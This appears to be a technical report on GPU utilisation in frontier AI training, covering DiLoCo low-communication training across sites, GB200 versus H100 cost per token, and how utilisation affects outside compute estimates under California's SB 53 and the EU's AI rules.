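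Each site needs somewhat more bandwidth as the number of sites grows. In an efficient exchange among n sites, each site sends 2 × (n − 1) ÷ n times the size of the gradients. With three sites, as in xAI's plan, each sends 2.7 TB per step, or 1.1 terabits per second on average.

Given these numbers, the "latency" that Bloomberg's sources complained about more likely came from links with too little bandwidth or from the ageing network equipment than from the distance between xAI's sites. Light covers 10 miles of fibre in about 80 microseconds, which is negligible in a training step that takes many seconds. Alternatively, xAI may have tried to split single copies of the model between the sites, where even short delays add up.

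Even with a fast link between sites, a large synchronous run still has other problems, such as frequent failures and small batches per copy of the model. Joining two sites adds another, because a cut cable between them stops training at both.

### Exchanging gradients less often

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train on its own for many steps between exchanges. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training. One round works like this:

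1. All sites start with the same parameters and keep a copy of them.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, for example 500. During this time, its chips exchange gradients only with others at the same site.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the saved copy. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
4. They apply the average to the saved copy, with some momentum from earlier rounds, so that parameters which keep moving in the same direction move further. All sites start the next round from the result.

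The differences are as large as ordinary gradients if each difference takes two bytes, but the sites send them far less often. If the sites run 500 steps of 20 seconds each between exchanges, they exchange differences for the trillion-parameter model once every 2.8 hours, and average traffic falls from 800 to 1.6 gigabits per second.

The table shows how much time the two sites would lose if all computing stopped during each exchange.

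| Link between the sites | Time to send 2 TB | Lost with an exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 89% | 7% | 1.6% |
| 800 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 16 terabits per second | 1 second | 5% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

DiLoCo therefore helps a lot on a slow link but very little on a fast one. Later versions reduce peak traffic further by sending a few layers at a time or using only four bits per number.

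The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Each site adjusts its copy to its own texts, and the average of two copies that have moved in different directions may be worse than one model trained on everything. The developer would then need more tokens to reach the same quality. On the 100-gigabit link, going from 100 to 500 steps between exchanges lets the chips do about 6 per cent more work. If the longer interval also means that the model needs over 6 per cent more tokens, the developer is better off with the shorter one. MFU doesn't measure this loss, because the chips are just as busy whether or not the model needs extra tokens.

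In the original tests, on models with at most 400 million parameters, eight groups that exchanged results every 500 steps did about as well as ordinary synchronous training. In Google's later experiments, on models with up to 10 billion parameters, using more groups tended to make the result slightly worse, but this effect shrank as the models grew. That trend is encouraging for large models, though a frontier model may have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest one tested.

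The company Prime Intellect tried the method over the open internet in 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 servers on three continents, with an exchange every 100 steps. It reported an MFU of 36 to 41 per cent, about the same as Meta's for Llama 3.1 405B. But the run used at most 112 GPUs at a time, and each server could hold the whole model, so it avoided most of the difficulties of a large cluster.

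In principle, DiLoCo would have suited xAI's three campuses. Colossus 1 could have used its own layout, and its H100s would not have slowed the Blackwells at every step. xAI would only have needed to give the slower site fewer steps or smaller batches per round so that all three finished together. However, xAI would have had to risk its most important model on a method publicly tested only on much smaller ones, while Anthropic was offering more than a billion dollars a month for the chips.

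## What do utilisation figures say about compute efficiency?

MFU doesn't measure training cost, electricity use or model quality, and a developer can improve all three while its MFU falls. Outsiders still need the figure because it is often the least certain number in their estimates of how much computing was used to train a model. Laws in California and the EU now depend on the amount of computing used.

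### Four kinds of efficiency

People who call a cluster "efficient" may mean any of these:

- Share of peak used, which is MFU.
- Tokens per dollar, or how much text a model trains on for each dollar spent on chips, power and buildings.
- Tokens per joule, the same ratio for energy. A joule is what a one-watt device uses in a second.
- Capability per FLOP, or how good a model becomes for the arithmetic spent on it.

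Beam's GB300s ran at half the MFU of the H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B, but each did more useful arithmetic (about 470 TFLOP/s against 400). Each GPU processed about 3,400 tokens per second for Beam and about 155 for Llama, a far wider gap, because Beam uses about a seventeenth as many parameters for each token. A larger dense model may learn more from each token, so Beam's training isn't necessarily 20 times as efficient.

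A benchmark by Patel and Nishball gives a cleaner comparison because only the number format changes. They trained GPT-3 on 128 H100s with software from December 2024. The table also includes their result for Llama 3 405B on 2,304 H100s. The BF16 cost for GPT-3 is calculated from its MFU.

| Model and format | MFU | Cost per million tokens | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, BF16 | 54% | about $0.79 | 3.63 |
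| GPT-3, FP8 | 39.5% | $0.54 | 2.46 |
| Llama 3 405B, BF16 | 54% | $1.95 | 8.8 |

Training in FP8 had a lower model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) than training in BF16, but each token cost about a third less and used about a third less energy. The two BF16 runs had the same MFU, but each token cost 2.5 times as much for Llama because it is the larger model.

The cost follows from a formula that SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* also uses for inference:

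cost per million tokens = cost per GPU-hour ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per GPU) × 1,000,000

At $1.42 per GPU-hour, which excludes any profit for a company renting out the GPUs, 54 cents per million tokens corresponds to about 730 tokens per second per GPU. The energy figures are less reliable. Multiplying joules per token by tokens per second gives about 1,800 W per GPU in both formats, so Patel and Nishball seem to have assumed the same power draw for each and divided it by the speed. The measured energy saving from FP8 might be somewhat different.

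Training Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens cost an estimated $29.1 million, compared with about $5 million for DeepSeek's model, which was trained at a lower MFU. Neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries.

Capability per FLOP is the hardest to measure, because it depends on the data and the model's design. Suppose one team needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to reach a certain quality and trains at 45 per cent MFU. A second team has better data, so it needs half as many FLOPs, but it trains at 30 per cent MFU. On the same cluster, the second team finishes in three quarters of the time.

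Developers sometimes deliberately give up speed for quality, as Reflection did by using 32-bit numbers for some of Beam's intermediate results. A developer can also benefit from FLOPs that someone else paid for. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. If so, part of MiniMax's capability came from computation on Anthropic's chips, which MiniMax's utilisation figures would not include.

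### Was the GB200 cheaper than the H100?

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball compared the H100 and GB200 on total cost of ownership, which covers buying and running them. An H100 server with its share of the network and storage cost a large cloud company about $250,000, or $31,000 per GPU. A GB200 rack cost $3.9 million, or $54,000 per GPU. With running costs included, a GB200 GPU cost about 1.6 times as much as an H100, so it has to train about 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying.

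The GB200's rated speed is 2.53 times the H100's, so it can run at a somewhat lower MFU and still match the H100 on cost and energy per token. If the H100 reaches 40 per cent, the GB200, at 1.6 times the cost, breaks even on cost at 40 × 1.6 ÷ 2.53, or 25 per cent. It breaks even on energy at 23 per cent, using Epoch AI's figures of 2,090 W for an installed GB200 GPU and 1,453 W for an H100. At 24 per cent, the GB200 would use less electricity per token than the H100 but cost more.

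Software has since changed the result. DeepSeek trained V3 at about 385 TFLOP/s per H800, counting only the necessary half of the attention computation. The table compares this with NVIDIA's successive GB200 benchmarks on the same model, assuming the GB200 still costs 1.6 times as much.

| GB200 result | TFLOP/s per GPU | Speed relative to H800 | Cost of the same work relative to H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
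| "Earlier" result cited by NVIDIA | 606 | 1.6 | 102% |
| March 2026 | 1,048 | 2.7 | 59% |
| August 2026 | 1,276 | 3.3 | 48% |

With the oldest software, the GB200 had no cost advantage. By August 2026 it did the same work for about half the cost. The table overstates the GB200's advantage because the H800 has slower links than the H100, DeepSeek's figure comes from a larger test on 2,048 GPUs, and software for the older chips has also improved.

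Reliability was the other problem in 2025. Patel and Nishball reported that the copper wiring joining the 72 GPUs in a rack still failed after long testing, and that operators had poor tools for finding the faults. They therefore count downtime and engineers' lost time as costs. If a GB200 trains twice as fast as an H100 at 1.6 times the cost, each token is 20 per cent cheaper. But that saving disappears if the GB200s make progress only 76 per cent of the time and the H100s 95 per cent.

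Reflection's results with the closely related GB300 were almost exactly that bad at first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives effective training time as 73 per cent for most of the main run. Reflection then relaunched the run with better fault detection, different alarm settings and a new checkpoint schedule, and reached 92 per cent over the last fifth of the steps. At that level, lost training time would no longer cancel the saving.

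The cost ratio has hardly changed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, using a July 2026 survey, puts a GB200 at $1.86 per hour and an H100 at $1.17, again a factor of 1.6. The GB200's advantage is much larger in inference. At the slowest of three response speeds, generating a million tokens cost 8 cents on GB200s and 59 cents on H100s. At the fastest, it cost 11 cents on GB200s and $2.18 on H100s. These results have little bearing on training, where the H100's weakness at serving many users quickly doesn't matter.

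### Estimating a model's training compute from outside

Training compute is the total number of FLOPs that went into a model. If a developer publishes the model's size and the number of training tokens, outsiders can calculate it directly. If not, they can estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × dense peak per chip × utilisation

For 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, the first three terms multiply to 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The rest depends on utilisation.

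| Utilisation | Training compute after 100 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 106 |
| 20% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 59 |
| 30% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 39 |
| 40% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 29 |

Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30 per cent for language models in an early description of the method. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs and fills gaps using similar models from the same period. Only 22 models in an Epoch AI analysis of training compute had a utilisation estimate, so there are few to compare against.

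Beam is a useful test because Reflection published both the hardware and the model's size. From the parameters and tokens, the main training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Here is what the hardware formula gives for 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days:

| Utilisation used | Estimate | Compared with the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, a common guess | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 times |
| 21%, Beam's steady MFU | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 times |
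| 18% MFU × 77% effective training time | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times |

Even the correct steady MFU gives an estimate that is more than 50% too high, because the formula multiplies it by all 21.9 days, including the time when nothing was training. The peak also has to be for the same number format used to measure the MFU. Combining the BF16 peak with an MFU measured against the FP8 peak gives half the true figure.

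For closed models, the other terms are often uncertain too. Epoch AI says its estimate for Grok 4 relies on often vague statements by xAI. It estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for Claude Opus 4, but labels the figure "speculative" and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

### The legal thresholds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The hypothetical run above would therefore produce a frontier model at 40 per cent utilisation, but at 11 per cent only if later training added another 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

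The largest models are moving well past the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it, and Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A twofold error in utilisation makes no legal difference for a run of 10²⁷ operations, because the run exceeds the threshold either way.

The EU has lower thresholds. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU presumes that a model is general-purpose above 10²³ FLOPs and that it poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. A developer has to notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold.

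In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) gives the same hardware formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed and U the average utilisation. If N changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. Developers may also count operations from the model's design. Either way, they must document their assumptions, and the estimate should be within 30 per cent. If the other terms are exact and a developer reports a utilisation of 30 per cent, the true utilisation should lie between 21 and 39 per cent.

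The guidelines don't define U precisely. They exclude recomputation and count every operation equally, whatever its number format, so U should be MFU. A developer who uses HFU or the "GPU busy" reading will overstate the compute used. California's definition doesn't exclude recomputation. If the run at 11 per cent MFU repeated every forward pass, it would execute about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, and someone could argue that it exceeds the threshold.

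For mixed clusters, the European Commission averages the peak speeds by number of chips. This gives the correct training compute only if U is weighted by peak speed. For the hypothetical xAI fleet, whose average MFU was 11 per cent weighted by peak speed but 13 per cent weighted by number of GPUs, using the 13 per cent figure would overstate the training compute by about 22 per cent.

The Commission also had to assume a utilisation figure in its worked examples. It used 50 per cent, which is higher than Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. For an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia's older A100s, the formula gives 10²³ FLOPs, which is the threshold for general-purpose models. At 25 per cent utilisation, the average in Nvidia's own fleet, the result would be about half the threshold.

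Reinforcement learning makes the calculation even harder. Beam's main training used well under 10²⁵ FLOPs, but Reflection then used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The European Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, which seems to include generating the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Without the shorter stages in between, Beam's total would pass 10²⁵ if the GPUs used for reinforcement learning averaged more than about 12 per cent of their BF16 peak. Reflection hasn't published that average, but 8 per cent is plausible for this kind of work and would keep the total below 10²⁵.

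### Who knows the utilisation

Only the developer normally knows all four terms. A cloud company knows how many chips it rents out and for how long, but it can't calculate MFU without the model's design and training speed. If the contract lets it collect Tensor Core readings, it could in principle estimate the arithmetic from them, as NVIDIA's TFU does, but that estimate would include recomputation and any experiments on the same chips.

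Regulators therefore depend on what developers tell them. California's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, considering whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether developers can tell before training that it will be. A threshold in operations does poorly on both criteria, since a developer starting a run on new chips may not know what utilisation it will reach. A threshold in chip-hours would be easier to verify, but it wouldn't distinguish a slow run from a fast one.

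### How much could better utilisation release?

If xAI's 11 per cent utilisation figure covered its whole fleet, raising it to 40 per cent would have given the company 3.6 times as much useful arithmetic from the same chips. During 2024, software updates made Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 benchmark run 57 per cent faster in BF16. The same gain on 100,000 H100s would be equivalent to adding about 57,000 chips, which would cost about $1.8 billion at $31,000 each.

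Most developers have less to gain than xAI. A developer at 40 per cent utilisation would get 35 per cent more computing from the same GPUs by matching the best H100 benchmarks, which reach 54 per cent. Power limits hold an H100 to about 74 per cent of its rated peak, so even perfect software could multiply that developer's computing by at most about 1.85.

Better reliability would also make more computing available. Beam would have had about 40 per cent more, without any faster programs, if its effective training time had been 92 per cent throughout and there had been no slow periods after restarts. But some idle hardware is useful as a backup. Reflection trained on only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important jobs. Beam's MFU doesn't count these spares, which total 768 GPUs across the 96 racks.

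The gain also depends on which work becomes faster. Suppose final runs take 9.6 per cent of GPU time, as at OpenAI in 2024, and reach 20 per cent MFU, while all other work runs at 10 per cent. Doubling the MFU of the final runs would raise the fleet's useful arithmetic by only 18 per cent. Raising the other work from 10 to 15 per cent would add 41 per cent, but would require tuning hundreds of short-lived experiments.

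Reinforcement learning has a lower maximum model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), because memory speed limits the GPUs that generate attempts. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* suggests judging token generation by the share of memory bandwidth in use instead. A GPU that reads from memory at full speed has no usable capacity left, even if its MFU is 5 per cent.

Utilisation also cannot rise above 100 per cent, whereas developers can keep buying chips. The performance of the leading clusters has doubled about every nine months, so raising utilisation from 40 to 54 per cent equals about four months of growth. Even xAI's factor of 3.6 would equal less than a year and a half of growth. Among the 22 models with known utilisation, Epoch AI found only a slight upward trend.

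### Is a low MFU a sign of weak engineering?

Low utilisation can reflect avoidable losses. Engineers have often found large ones on hardware that seemed to be working, such as when a forgotten debugging option slowed one of NVIDIA's jobs 2.5-fold. The Information found xAI's 11 per cent utilisation especially surprising because the company had a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way NVIDIA recommends. Rivals with similar chips face many of the same obstacles, so a figure far below theirs needs some explanation.

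But MFU can also fall because of good decisions, such as moving to faster chips, choosing an MoE design, training in FP8, using longer texts, or spending more GPU time on reinforcement learning and small experiments.

A developer's MFU can also be low because of the servers it rents. Patel and Nishball found that Google Cloud's older H100 servers had an MFU 10 per cent below average for models of about 70 billion parameters and 15 to 20 per cent below for MoE models. They concluded that customers should pay 10 to 20 per cent less rent for them. A developer using these servers could report a lower MFU than a competitor even if its engineers did excellent work.

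That comparison is informative because the chips and models were alike. MFU is good evidence about engineering when two teams train similar models on the same chip in the same format, or when one team's figure changes over time. Comparing a figure for a whole fleet with one for a single well-tuned run provides poor evidence.

SpaceX's decision to write new training software is probably better evidence that the old software was weak than the 11 per cent utilisation figure is, because its engineers could see how training time was being used. The decision isn't conclusive, though. They were also preparing for a cluster of 220,000 GB300s, and software that had been adequate for H100s might have needed replacing anyway.
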